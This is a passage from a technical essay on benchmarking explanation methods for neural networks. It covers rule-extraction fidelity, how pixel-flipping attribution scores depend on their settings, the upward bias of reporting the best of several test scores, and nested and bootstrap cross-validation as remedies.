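| Y | 25 rules, 84% | 80 rules, 92% | 400 rules, 94% |

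Y has the highest fidelity overall. With a limit of 30 rules, X reaches 88% fidelity and Y reaches 84%, but with a limit of 100, Y reaches 92% and X reaches 90%. To reach 90% fidelity, X needs 60 rules and Y needs 80. A benchmark that reported only the most faithful configuration of each method would hide X's advantage for short rule sets.

The published MiniBooNE figures allow only a rough version of this comparison. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that extracting from half the training data also halved the number of ECLAIRE's rules and lowered fidelity by at most 0.5 points. ECLAIRE would then have about 740 rules and a fidelity of at least 94.1%, while PedC5.0 reaches 94.1% with 151 rules. Lowering μ to give PedC5.0 more rules probably wouldn't raise its fidelity to ECLAIRE's 94.6%, because its grid already included values below the best one. So ECLAIRE has a small advantage for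 someone who accepts well over a thousand rules, but the paper's tables give no ECLAIRE result to compare for someone who wants 150.

### When the score has settings of its own

Measuring the fidelity of rules is simple because the experimenter only has to count how often they agree with the network. An attribution map makes no predictions to compare with the network's, so researchers test it indirectly by pixel flipping. They replace the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and record the network's confidence in its original answer after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls early and the area under the curve is small. This score, also called deletion, requires choosing what to replace the pixels with, how many to replace at each step, and whether to normalise the attributions first.

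Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how much these choices matter for three methods. Saliency uses the gradient of the output at each pixel, LRP passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer, and KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that works for any model. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Saliency had the best (lowest) score when random noise replaced the pixels, with 20.2 against 23.9 for KernelSHAP and 25.2 for LRP. When blurring replaced them, LRP scored best, with 19.3 against 23.0 for Saliency and 24.9 for KernelSHAP. Both replacements are common in the literature.

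They then collected 18 accepted settings per dataset (three step sizes, three replacements, with or without normalisation) and searched for the one that most favoured a chosen method over the other two. On a dataset of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Saliency came first each time. The setting that most favoured KernelSHAP still cut Saliency's lead over it from about 3% to 0.6%.

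The proposed remedy is to rank the methods under all 18 settings and average the ranks. Saliency wins on three of the four datasets under the standard settings but has the worst average rank on all four, including ImageNet. The search for favourable settings maximised differences in score, not in rank, so it may have missed ImageNet settings in which Saliency loses. If so, rankings are even easier to manipulate than the experiment suggests. But averaging takes many more runs, someone must still decide which settings are acceptable, and the ranks depend on which methods are included.

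The choice of replacement can change which pixel matters more, even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose pixel A has value 0.1 and weight 5, and pixel B has value 0.9 and weight 1. Setting A to zero changes the output by 0.5, and setting B to zero changes it by 0.9, so B matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A matters more. Each ranking is correct for the replacement used. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear models, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients are among the optimal methods when pixels are set to zero. When noise is added, the optimal methods are Saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

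Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, counted the resulting disagreements. They ranked six attribution methods and a random baseline on 100 images in each of 40 set-ups, which combined five ways of filling in removed patches, four numbers of patches and two networks. Removing the most influential patches first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential first gave 23. Some of this variation comes from using two networks, but the rankings were more closely related to the choice of filling and the number of patches than to the network.

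Part of the problem is that the filling limits how well any method can score. Let R be the area under the confidence curve when patches disappear in random order, M the area when the most influential go first, and L the area when the least influential go first. A method can beat the random order by at most R in the first test (R − M) and by at most 1 − R in the second (L − R). If the filling confuses the network quickly, R is small, and the first test can hardly separate good methods from bad ones. Blücher and colleagues add the two gains:

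symmetric relevance gain = (R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

R cancels out. This score produced only 7 different rankings across the 40 set-ups, and the remaining differences were in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. For LRP, the variance across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 on the separate tests.

This is a clear improvement, but Picard and colleagues still found disagreements when they tried the combined score on more methods and more kinds of replacement. They also warn against taking stability as proof of quality. The insertion score starts from an image made only of replacement values and restores the most important pixels first. In their tests, it gave much more stable rankings than deletion, but 80% of its value came from images very unlike those the network was trained on.

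A benchmark's settings can also favour a method that uses the same ones. Some attribution methods work by removing patches, so they too need a filling to replace what they remove. Blücher and colleagues found that these methods usually scored best when their filling matched the benchmark's. In one test, Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, scored 0.47 with the matching filling and 0.40 with another. LRP, the best method that doesn't remove patches, scored 0.35, so Shapley values beat it with either filling, but by more with the matching one.

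A poor setting can completely hide the differences between methods. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared attribution methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When black patches replaced the removed ones, every method had a deletion score between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. When the network ignored the removed patches, the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, both scored 0.336, against 0.512 for the random order. These two swapped places or tied depending on the replacement, but their confidence intervals overlapped every time. The study is therefore stronger evidence that black patches make a bad test than that the best method depends on the replacement.

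### Tests with a known answer

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand for many of the tests in *XAI-Units*, so those tests don't require replacing pixels. In one, the weight of a numerical feature depends on a yes-or-no feature, much as the importance of salary for a credit score might depend on the client's age. Because the researchers set every weight, they know what each feature contributed and can score an attribution method by its mean squared error.

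Because a hand-built network is known to follow the intended rule, any error in the attribution also has to come from the method. A trained network may have learned something other than the rule behind the data, so an attribution that looks wrong may describe the network correctly. The tests also revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements attribution.

Only six of the twelve kinds of test provide complete correct attributions, though. Four others mark only which features or image regions should matter, and two have no correct answer. Some of the answers depend on what "contribution" means. In one test, the correct attribution for a feature with value zero, such as a heart rate of zero, is non-zero, but methods that multiply by the input's value may give it none. A method can also pass every test and still fail on a large trained network.

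Rule extraction has a similar test in XOR, where only the first two of the ten features matter. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues counted how often the extracted rules used each feature. ECLAIRE's rules rarely used the other eight, while many of REM-D's and DeepRED*'s did. This is good evidence that ECLAIRE recovers the task better, but weaker evidence that it describes the network better. The network is only 96.6% accurate, so it may also use some of the other features. The hand-built XOR network in the DeepRED experiments doesn't have this problem.

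### When a decision needs one number

A program that tunes μ has to return one value, and a hospital can adopt only one rule set. A Pareto front or a table of seven scores doesn't determine which to choose, so the practical solution is to pick one score for selection before the runs and publish the others next to it.

The score can still take size into account. A limit such as "the highest fidelity with at most 50 rules" is easy to explain. Another option is to subtract a fixed penalty for each rule, but the size of the penalty can decide which method wins. At 0.01 points of fidelity per rule, ECLAIRE beats PedC5.0 on MB-ER, where its fidelity is 1.7 points higher with 27 more rules, but loses on MAGIC, where its fidelity is 2.0 points higher with 338 more. At 0.001 points per rule, it wins on both but still loses on MiniBooNE.

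*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) gives an example in which two image maps had almost the same insertion and deletion scores, although one highlighted far more of the image than necessary. The paper's own score, which subtracts a penalty for size, was 0.617 for the focused map and −0.019 for the larger one. Nearly all of that gap comes from the penalty, so someone who didn't mind large maps would have no reason to accept it.

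The other scores matter most when a method optimises the chosen score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) introduces an attribution method that directly optimises insertion and deletion. Beating other methods on those scores alone would show little more than that the optimisation worked, so the paper tests two kinds of replacement and also measures the smallest change that alters the network's prediction.

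*MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for a family of image networks, follows this approach closely. The researchers chose replacement by the average colour as the main test in advance, selected configurations on separate calibration data, and scored them on 1,000 new images. They then repeated the test with blurring, without changing the maps or configurations. A rule-extraction benchmark could similarly choose μ by fidelity under a fixed limit on the number of rules, then publish the fidelity, AUC and size of every configuration it tried. Calculating these scores takes little extra time because the search has already extracted the rule sets.

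## Why the best of several test scores is too high, and by how much

Whichever score is used to choose μ, the samples it is computed on matter. In an appendix to the 2021 benchmark, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say they tried several values of μ for every method and report only the rule set "that performed the best on the testing dataset". They therefore used the same samples to choose the configuration and to compute its published score. Such a score is a selected maximum, meaning the highest of several test scores, reported as the method's score. It is too high on average, even if each individual score is unbiased, because the search favours configurations that happened to do well on those samples.

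### Why the maximum is biased upwards

Suppose an experimenter tries K configurations. Write t_k for the true fidelity of configuration k, meaning its average over endlessly many test sets, and s_k for its score on the one test set at hand. Then

s_k = t_k + e_k,

where the noise e_k is zero on average. The highest score is at least as high as each of the others, so for every k

max(s₁, …, s_K) ≥ s_k.

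Now average both sides over all possible test sets. The right side becomes t_k. Since the inequality holds for every k, it also holds for the configuration with the highest true fidelity:

E[max(s₁, …, s_K)] ≥ max(t₁, …, t_K),

where E stands for the average. The two sides are equal only if a truly best configuration always gets the highest score. If luck can ever put a worse one ahead, the reported score is too high on average.

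For example, suppose two configurations each have a true fidelity of 90% and score either 88% or 92% with equal probability, independently of each other. The better score is 92% in three cases out of four and 88% otherwise, so it averages 91%, which is one point too high even though each configuration's own score is right on average.

Suppose instead that the second configuration has a true fidelity of 88% and scores 86% or 90%. The better score then averages 90.5%, half a point above the best true fidelity. But the worse configuration wins in one case out of four, so the winner's true fidelity averages only 89.5%. A user who adopts the winner therefore gets a fidelity that is, on average, one point below the published score. If the second configuration's true fidelity were 85%, it could never win, and there would be no bias.

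Real differences between configurations therefore reduce the bias. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves in general that, for the same noise, the excess over the best true score is never larger when the true scores differ than when they are equal. A calculation that assumes equal true scores thus gives an upper limit on the bias of one method.

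### The size of the bias for normal noise

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the bias has an exact value. Assume that K configurations have equal true scores and independent noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score then exceeds the true score by σ·d(K) on average, where

d(K) = ∫ x · K · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(K−1) dx.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The power K − 1 is there because the other K − 1 draws must all fall below x, and the factor K because any of the draws may be the highest. These are the values for the grid sizes in the 2021 benchmark:

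| Configurations tried (K) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum d(K) | 0 | 0.85 | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

Each extra configuration adds less bias than the one before. Going from 3 configurations to 14 doubles the bias, while going from 14 to 17 adds only 0.09 standard deviations. The bias has no upper limit, though, and at 1,000 configurations d(K) is about 3.2.

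Independent noise is unrealistic here, because all configurations of a method answer the same test samples. If a test set happens to contain many easy samples, every score goes up. To allow for this, split the noise into two parts:

e_k = σ · (√ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · U_k).

C is common to all configurations, U_k belongs to configuration k alone, and ρ is the correlation between any two scores. C moves all scores by the same amount, so it can't change which one is highest, and it averages zero. Only the individual part is left for the maximum to exploit:

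bias = σ · √(1 − ρ) · d(K).

A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves 32% of it. The noise that differs between configurations has standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ), which is the noise unit used below.

Correlation also makes the number of configurations a poor measure of how much a search can gain. Trees grown with μ = 5 and μ = 6 are often nearly the same, so trying 14 neighbouring values may raise the best score only about as much as a few independent tries would. With invented correlations of 0.9 among the scores for ECLAIRE's 14 values on MB-ER and 0.5 among those for REM-D's three widely spaced values, the bias would be slightly larger for REM-D (0.60σ) than for ECLAIRE (0.54σ).

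### Which published gaps are at risk

The table below applies the formula to ECLAIRE and REM-D. It is only an illustration, because it assumes that every μ gives a method the same true fidelity, that one noise unit fits both methods, and that the experimenters chose μ by fidelity. If they chose it by accuracy, the bias in fidelity is smaller, because it is multiplied by the correlation between the noise in the two scores. A plus sign means that the bias favours ECLAIRE.

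| Task | Values of μ (ECLAIRE / REM-D) | Difference in bias (noise units) | ECLAIRE's lead in fidelity (points) | Noise unit that would explain the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 14 / 11 | +0.12 | 3.2 | 27 |
| MB-ER | 14 / 3 | +0.86 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| MB-HIST | 14 / 3 | +0.86 | 0.0 | – |
| MAGIC | 7 / 11 | −0.23 | 6.3 | none |
| MiniBooNE | 11 / 17 | −0.21 | 7.3 | none |
| Letters | 11 / 6 | +0.32 | 51.7 | 160 |

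On MB-ER, trying 14 configurations against three gives ECLAIRE an advantage of 0.86 noise units (1.70 − 0.85, calculated before rounding). For this advantage to account for the whole 2.4-point lead, the noise that differs between configurations would have to be about 2.8 points (2.4 / 0.86).

The real noise is almost certainly smaller. Each of the 1,980 samples is in a test fold once, so a mean over five folds is the share of 1,980 yes-or-no outcomes that are agreements. At a fidelity of 94.7%, the choice of samples alone gives that share a standard error of 0.5 points. The spread between folds, which also reflects differences in training data, gives REM-D's mean a standard error of 2.1 / √5, or 0.9 points. Both figures include the shared part of the noise, which doesn't contribute to the bias.

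ECLAIRE's lead shrinks more if only its own score is inflated, as it would be if one of REM-D's three values was clearly the best and would have won anyway. If ECLAIRE's 14 scores were independent, its bias would then be 1.70 × 0.5, or about 0.9 points, which would cut its lead from the published 2.4 points to 1.5. That would reduce the lead from 2.5 standard errors to 1.6. So selection probably didn't create ECLAIRE's lead on MB-ER, but it could make the lead much less certain.

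A larger number of tries doesn't explain ECLAIRE's leads on MAGIC, because REM-D and PedC5.0 both had more tries than ECLAIRE. With a noise unit of 0.8 points, taken from REM-D's spread between folds, correcting for the number of tries would raise ECLAIRE's lead over REM-D from 6.3 to about 6.5 points. Its 2.0-point lead over PedC5.0 would also grow, since PedC5.0 had ten values of μ and ECLAIRE had seven.

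MB-HIST is the task where selection could change the ranking. ECLAIRE and REM-D tie at 89.4%, but ECLAIRE had 14 tries and REM-D had three. With a noise unit of 0.8 points for both, ECLAIRE gained 0.7 points more from the search, so REM-D may be slightly better. If the experimenters chose μ by AUC, selection could also account for half or more of ECLAIRE's 2.9-point lead in AUC on this task. A noise unit of 3.4 points would account for the whole lead, and the spread between folds suggests standard errors of 1.7 points for ECLAIRE and 3.0 for REM-D.

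The networks' own accuracies are also the best of several scores if, as the appendix suggests, the networks were chosen by test performance. XOR had up to 240 candidate networks, for which d(K) is about 2.8. The standard error of an accuracy of 96.6% on 1,000 samples is 0.6 points, so the published figure could be up to 1.6 points too high if all candidates were equally good and independent. The real excess is probably much smaller because the candidates shared their test samples.

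### When the noise is not normal

A few strange configurations with rare but very lucky scores would not follow the normal formula. For such cases, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, derive the largest bias that any distribution of noise can produce. If no two scores are negatively correlated, the expected maximum of the noise is at most

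((K − 1) / K) · √V,

where V is the sum of the K noise variances. With the same standard deviation σ for every configuration, this becomes σ(K − 1)/√K, which is 1.15σ for three configurations and 3.47σ for 14. The normal values are 0.85σ and 1.70σ. Even in this worst case, a standard error of 0.5 points would raise ECLAIRE's fidelity on MB-ER by only 1.7 points, less than its lead of 2.4.

Viakhirev and colleagues also measured how close real selections come to the bound. They ran one language model on four question sets with eight combinations of settings, such as whether the prompt included worked examples. They also trained small classifiers on three datasets, which gave them five more groups of candidates. They treated each candidate's score on all available questions as its true score. They then drew small test sets at random, 20,000 times for each set-up, and recorded the highest score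 each time.

With 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the highest of the eight test scores was on average 3.09 percentage points above the best true score. The configuration that got it had a true score 0.44 points below the best, so its published score would be 3.53 points too high. Choosing by test score therefore led to only a slightly worse configuration here, and the much larger error was in the reported score.

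The eight candidates in that test answered the same 64 questions. When each candidate got eight questions of its own, the excess rose from 3.09 to 18.87 points, because each score had more noise and none of it was common to all candidates. The 2021 benchmark used the better of these two designs, with the same test folds for all configurations.

The normal formula is also accurate in these experiments when the test set is large. With 16 questions in total, the measured bias was typically 60% of what a normal model with the same correlations predicts, and with 1,024 questions it was 96%. A test on 1,980 tumour samples should be closer to the 1,024-question result. These experiments measure only the noise from the choice of test questions, since nobody retrained a candidate or changed the training data. Rule extraction also has noise from retraining and from the choice of training data.

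### A measured case: *Winning by Peeking*

The bias can be much smaller than a quick calculation suggests and still decide a comparison. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found this in a benchmark of their own AutoML program, ORCETRA, which tries many standard models on a table of data and keeps the best one. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds, ORCETRA had the best score on 57.1% of 513 datasets, compared with 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML, two established programs.

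ORCETRA had picked its models by their test scores, whereas the other two programs picked theirs on training data and used the test data once. It had also run for a median of 120 seconds, because it checked the clock only between models. Zhang and Zhao repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets with an externally enforced deadline and equal computing resources, and had ORCETRA choose its model on validation data. Its share of wins on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it was no longer significantly better than either competitor.

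The new runs recorded a validation score and a test score for every model, which made it possible to separate the two causes. On 104 datasets, choosing by test score gave ORCETRA 37.5% of the wins, and choosing from the same models by validation score gave it 32.7%, so the selection rule accounted for 4.8 percentage points. Most of the remaining loss came from the computing time, so a biased score may not be the biggest fault in a benchmark.

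Choosing a model on test data raised its measured accuracy by an average of 0.27 points across 79 classification datasets. Before the new runs, Zhang and Zhao had calculated an upper bound of 1.30 points from σ√(2 ln K), where σ is the standard error of one model's accuracy. They attribute most of the difference to testing the models on the same rows, which makes the noise they share cancel out.

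Part of the difference comes from the formula, though. For the assumed 40 models, √(2 ln K) is 2.72, while d(K) is 2.16. The new searches also reached a median of only 16 models, for which d(K) is 1.77. Together, these corrections lower the estimate from 1.30 to about 0.85 points. A correlation of 0.9 between the models' scores would reduce it further to 0.27. The true correlation may be lower, however, because the models were not equally good and the measured figure compares the maximum with the score of a model already chosen well using validation data.

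The bias also varied widely between datasets. It was zero on two thirds of the 79 datasets, because validation and test data gave the same result, and 3.25 points on one dataset. The small average bias still mattered because the programs' scores were so close. In the original benchmark, ORCETRA's median lead over the better competitor was 0.10 points on classification tasks.

Significance tests did not reveal the bias. In the original results, a test of how often ORCETRA beat FLAML gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵. Such a test checks whether one program wins more often than expected by chance, and a bias that always favours that program can produce the same result. Testing on more datasets would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

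### Does the bias shrink on large datasets?

Two of the 2026 papers seem to disagree about dataset size. De la Pena and colleagues call the bias "primarily a small-sample phenomenon". They prove that when models have equal true scores, the expected maximum of their summed noise over n test samples grows in proportion to √n. A published score is an average, so the sum is divided by n and the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as many test samples therefore halve the bias. If one model is truly better than the rest, the bias also tends to zero as n grows.

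But Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, reports that the inflation from choosing models on test data hardly depends on size. The study covers 2,047 datasets with two classes and a median of about 1,900 rows. Roth took 19 configurations of three kinds of model (random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees), drew some of them at random and kept the one with the best test AUC. The comparison was a single configuration picked at random. On a scale where a perfect AUC is 1, the average differences were:

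| Configurations tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in AUC | −0.021 | −0.002 | +0.022 | +0.040 | +0.043 | +0.044 |

With ten configurations, the difference was positive on 92% of the datasets. It had almost no correlation with the logarithm of the number of rows (−0.04).

The baseline explains most of the disagreement. A random configuration is worse on average than the best one, and this would be true even with an infinitely large test set. The measured difference therefore has two parts:

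E[max s] − mean t = (E[max s] − max t) + (max t − mean t).

The first bracket is the selection bias, which shrinks as the test set grows. The second is the real advantage of the best configuration over an average one, which stays the same however large the test set is. If a random forest, a logistic regression and a decision tree have true AUCs of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, choosing the best instead of a random one raises the expected AUC by 0.04 without any selection bias. That is as large as the effect Roth measured with ten configurations.

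Roth recognises this and tries to separate the parts in a later analysis. It uses a second experiment, which trains one kind of model with ten random seeds and reports the best result instead of the average. The seeds should all have the same true AUC, so any gain should be pure noise. The analysis repeats both experiments on samples of different sizes:

| Rows | Gain from the best of several configurations | Gain from the best of ten seeds | Roth's estimate of the noise share |
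|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 8% |

On large datasets, almost all of the gain comes from choosing a model that really is better, which Roth doesn't count as leakage. The evidence therefore supports de la Pena and colleagues' claim that the selection bias becomes small.

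The exact shares are less certain. With one configuration, both sides of the first comparison pick at random, so the difference should be zero, but it is −0.021. Over 2,047 datasets, that is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the two sides must differ systematically, rather than through noise as Roth suggests. The other differences in the table are therefore uncertain by a similar amount.

The drop between 2,000 and 5,000 rows is also steeper than the 1/√n rule predicts. For the seeds, the rule predicts a fall from 0.059 to 0.037, but Roth measured a fall to 0.007. The change of datasets may explain part of the drop, because there are 239 datasets at 1,000 and 2,000 rows but at most 152 at each size from 5,000 rows upwards. At 2,000 rows, the gain from seeds is also larger than the gain from configurations, which shouldn't happen if the seeds measure only part of the same effect.

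A separate experiment on seeds is more convincing. Roth trained random forests on 1,965 datasets and compared the best of several seeds with the average. If the normal formula is right, one noise unit should fit all the results, and 0.0105 does:

| Seeds tried | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gain in AUC | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 0.0105 × d(K) | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

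Logistic regression gained nothing from any number of seeds, because every seed gives the same model. This is good evidence that d(K) describes how the bias grows with the number of tries. But the gain from ten seeds is 0.016 here and 0.045 in Roth's main experiment on seeds. If 0.016 is closer to the truth, noise makes up about 40% of the 0.040 gain from ten configurations, rather than the roughly 90% that Roth estimates for a median-sized dataset.

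In the 2021 benchmark, MiniBooNE has 77 times as many samples as MB-HIST, so for the same search, the bias from chance differences in the test samples should be about nine times smaller on MiniBooNE. ECLAIRE's 0.5-point lead over PedC5.0 on MiniBooNE is therefore less likely to result from selection than a lead of the same size on MB-HIST would be.

Roth also reports that 95% intervals for the AUC, calculated from the spread over five folds, contained the true value only 55% of the time. The folds share most of their training data, which makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.7. Correcting for this would raise REM-D's standard error on MB-ER from 0.9 to 1.6 points, still well below the 2.8 points needed to explain ECLAIRE's lead if both methods are equally noisy.

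### Does the bias cancel if every method gets the same treatment?

ORCETRA was the only program in its comparison that chose on test data, so the other programs' scores had no similar bias to offset its own. In the 2021 benchmark, every method's μ was chosen on test data. If this made all the scores too high by the same amount, the ranking would still be right.

For methods A and B with equal true scores within each method, the error in the gap between them is

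u_A · d(K_A) − u_B · d(K_B),

where u is a method's noise unit. The error is zero if both methods have the same noise unit and the same number of tries. REM-D and DeepRED* come close to this on MAGIC, where they searched the same 11 values of μ and their fidelities varied equally between folds. Their near-tie there is unlikely to be an artefact of selection.

Giving each method the same number of tries does not make the comparison fair. If two methods each try 14 configurations, with noise units of 0.5 and 1.5 points, picking the best test score raises their results by 0.9 and 2.6 points. The less stable method gains a 1.7-point advantage from noise alone. Choosing on test data therefore favors instability, which is a weakness in a method meant to explain a network.

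In the 2021 benchmark, this bias probably favoured REM-D over ECLAIRE, because REM-D's fidelity varied more between folds on every task except Letters. On MB-ER, the standard deviation was 2.1 points for REM-D and 0.2 for ECLAIRE. If the noise units are proportional to these, REM-D gained up to 0.8 points from three tries and ECLAIRE less than 0.2 from 14. But ECLAIRE's standard deviation of 0.2 is suspiciously low. With 396 test samples per fold, chance alone should produce about 1.1 points, and a value as low as 0.2 would occur in fewer than one in a hundred benchmarks. It may be a misprint or due to chance, so it remains uncertain which method the bias favoured on MB-ER.

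The bias also depends on how much a method's results change with μ. On XOR, PedC5.0 and ECLAIRE were each tried with 14 values of μ, but PedC5.0's best result was an empty rule set. Very probably all 14 values gave the same empty rule set, in which case there was nothing to select and no bias. ECLAIRE's 14 rule sets could differ, so picking the best one could inflate its score. ECLAIRE leads by 38 points, so this doesn't change the ranking, but it could on a task where the methods are closer.

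Even if the bias cancels exactly when methods are compared, each score is still too high. ECLAIRE's fidelity on new patients is likely to be somewhat below the 94.7% reported for MB-ER.

Comparisons between papers have the same problem, because experimenters search differently. ECLAIRE's accuracy of 91.8% on XOR is the best result from 14 values of μ, and could be up to 2.0 points too high if the scores were independent. The 94.0% in *xDNN(ASP)* is the best result from five network designs picked in a larger search. Neither paper reports its other scores, so a reader can't work out how much of the 2.2-point difference comes from the two searches.

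## A procedure for tuning, testing and reporting

An experimenter can remove the selection bias by choosing each configuration on one set of samples and scoring it on another. The full procedure combines this with the earlier decisions about the network, the intermediate extractor, the search budget and the score. In order, the experimenter should:

1. Write down the question and the score that will decide it, such as the highest fidelity with at most 50 rules.
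2. Split the data into five folds. Each fold serves once as test data, while the other four are the development data.
3. Train candidate networks on the development data, choose one by its validation accuracy and freeze it, so that no method gains from a network picked to suit it.
4. Fix the intermediate extractor, the list of configurations and the time limit for every method.
5. Extract rules with each configuration from part of the development data, score them on the rest, and choose each method's best configuration.
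6. Extract rules again from all the development data with the chosen configuration, and score them once on the test fold.
7. Repeat steps 3, 5 and 6 for the other folds, with several networks and random seeds in each.
8. Compare two methods by the difference between their scores on the same network and the same test samples.

Scoring only once is the hardest rule to keep, because the experimenter may notice a programming error only when a test score looks odd. The experimenter then has to correct the error, check and rerun every method, and report the rerun. Checking only the method with the disappointing score would favour that method. The final extraction also uses more samples than the tuning runs, so it may exceed the time limit. The experimenter can handle this case with a rule fixed before anyone sees a test score, such as using the next-best configuration.

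Step 5 can give misleading results if the network was trained on the validation samples. The network may have memorised their labels, and rules extracted from it can then reproduce labels they couldn't have predicted for new samples, which would inflate the rules' accuracy. Fidelity is less affected because the rules only have to match the network's outputs, but the network may still behave differently on samples it was trained on. Setting the validation samples aside before training the network solves both problems but leaves fewer samples for training.

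### Three ways to score a tuned method

Cross-validation can help choose a model or assess one. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first separating the two uses clearly. If an experimenter uses the same round of cross-validation for both, the published score was chosen because it was the highest, even though no rule set was tested on its own training samples.

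Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how much tuning can bias a cross-validated error estimate. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples, 6,000 random features and two classes that did not differ, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier and kept the settings with the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, which assign a sample to the nearest class average, and 41.7% for support vector machines, which draw a boundary between the classes. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

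The simplest remedy is a single held-out test set. The experimenter sets some samples aside, tunes on the rest, and scores the chosen configuration once on the held-out samples. This score is unbiased for the extracted rule set, but it may slightly understate what the method could achieve with all the data, because the rules come from fewer samples. The drawback is the score's variance. For one test fold of MB-ER, the standard error is about 1.1 points. With C configurations and one validation split, this procedure requires C + 1 extractions.

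**Nested cross-validation** repeats this for every fold. In the outer loop, the experimenter sets aside one of K folds for testing. In the inner loop, they run cross-validation on the remaining K − 1 folds to choose a configuration. They then extract rules from all K − 1 folds with that configuration and score the rules on the outer fold. The estimate is the average of the K outer scores. The chosen value of μ may differ between outer folds, so the estimate describes the method together with its tuning, which is what a user would run.

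Testing on all five folds lowers the standard error on MB-ER to about 0.5 points. The number of extractions is

K × ((K − 1) × C + 1),

which grows with the square of the number of folds.

Varma and Simon found nested cross-validation almost unbiased, but a little pessimistic. On data with no real differences between the classes, it estimated the error of shrunken centroids at 54.2%, when the true error was 50%. On data with real differences, it estimated the error of support vector machines at 35.3%, when the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both gaps to training on 39 samples instead of 40. This can't explain the first gap, because every classifier has an error of 50% on such data, however many samples it trains on. The more likely cause is that their outer loop left out one sample at a time. With two classes of 20, leaving out a sample from one class puts the other in the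 majority, so a classifier that leans towards the majority will tend to get the missing sample wrong. Larger stratified folds avoid this imbalance.

**Bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation (BBC-CV)** avoids the inner loop. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, observe that ordinary cross-validation already yields a prediction for every sample from every configuration. The bias correction only needs to resample those predictions. Applied to fidelity on MB-ER, the method works like this:

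1. Run five-fold cross-validation with all 14 configurations and record whether the rules agree with the network on each held-out sample. This gives a table with 1,980 rows and 14 columns.
2. Draw 1,980 rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it. Some rows come up several times, and about 37% never come up.
3. Find the column with the highest fidelity on the drawn rows.
4. Calculate the fidelity of that column on the rows that never came up.
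5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the results of step 4.

Steps 3 and 4 use different samples, so a configuration that wins in step 3 by luck has no advantage in step 4. The procedure requires K × C extractions. The 2021 benchmark must already have produced such a table for every method, so BBC-CV would have required no further extractions.

Tsamardinos and colleagues tested BBC-CV on 98,000 simulated tables with 20 to 1,000 samples and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The uncorrected score overestimated accuracy in every setting, by up to 17 percentage points, but the bias shrank towards zero as the number of samples increased. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. BBC-CV's estimates were lower than those of nested cross-validation by 1.3 points on average and 3.4 points at worst, with 20 samples. BBC-CV probably underestimates accuracy because, in each bootstrap draw,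 it chooses a configuration using only about 63% of the distinct samples.

They also tried 610 configurations on samples from nine real datasets. The uncorrected score was again too high with up to 100 samples, and its bias approached zero as the number of samples grew. Nested cross-validation and BBC-CV both had a low bias that varied between datasets. According to the paper's abstract, BBC-CV has a smaller bias and variance than the alternatives. But in the simulations its bias was not smaller than that of nested cross-validation, and the paper gives no variances for nested cross-validation.

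The main reason to use BBC-CV is therefore that it needs fewer training runs than nested cross-validation. Repeating it ten times with new folds takes about as many runs as nested cross-validation, and with 40 or more samples, the repeated version led to better models on most of the datasets. For MB-ER, with 1,980 samples and only 14 configurations, either correction would probably change the scores by less than a point.

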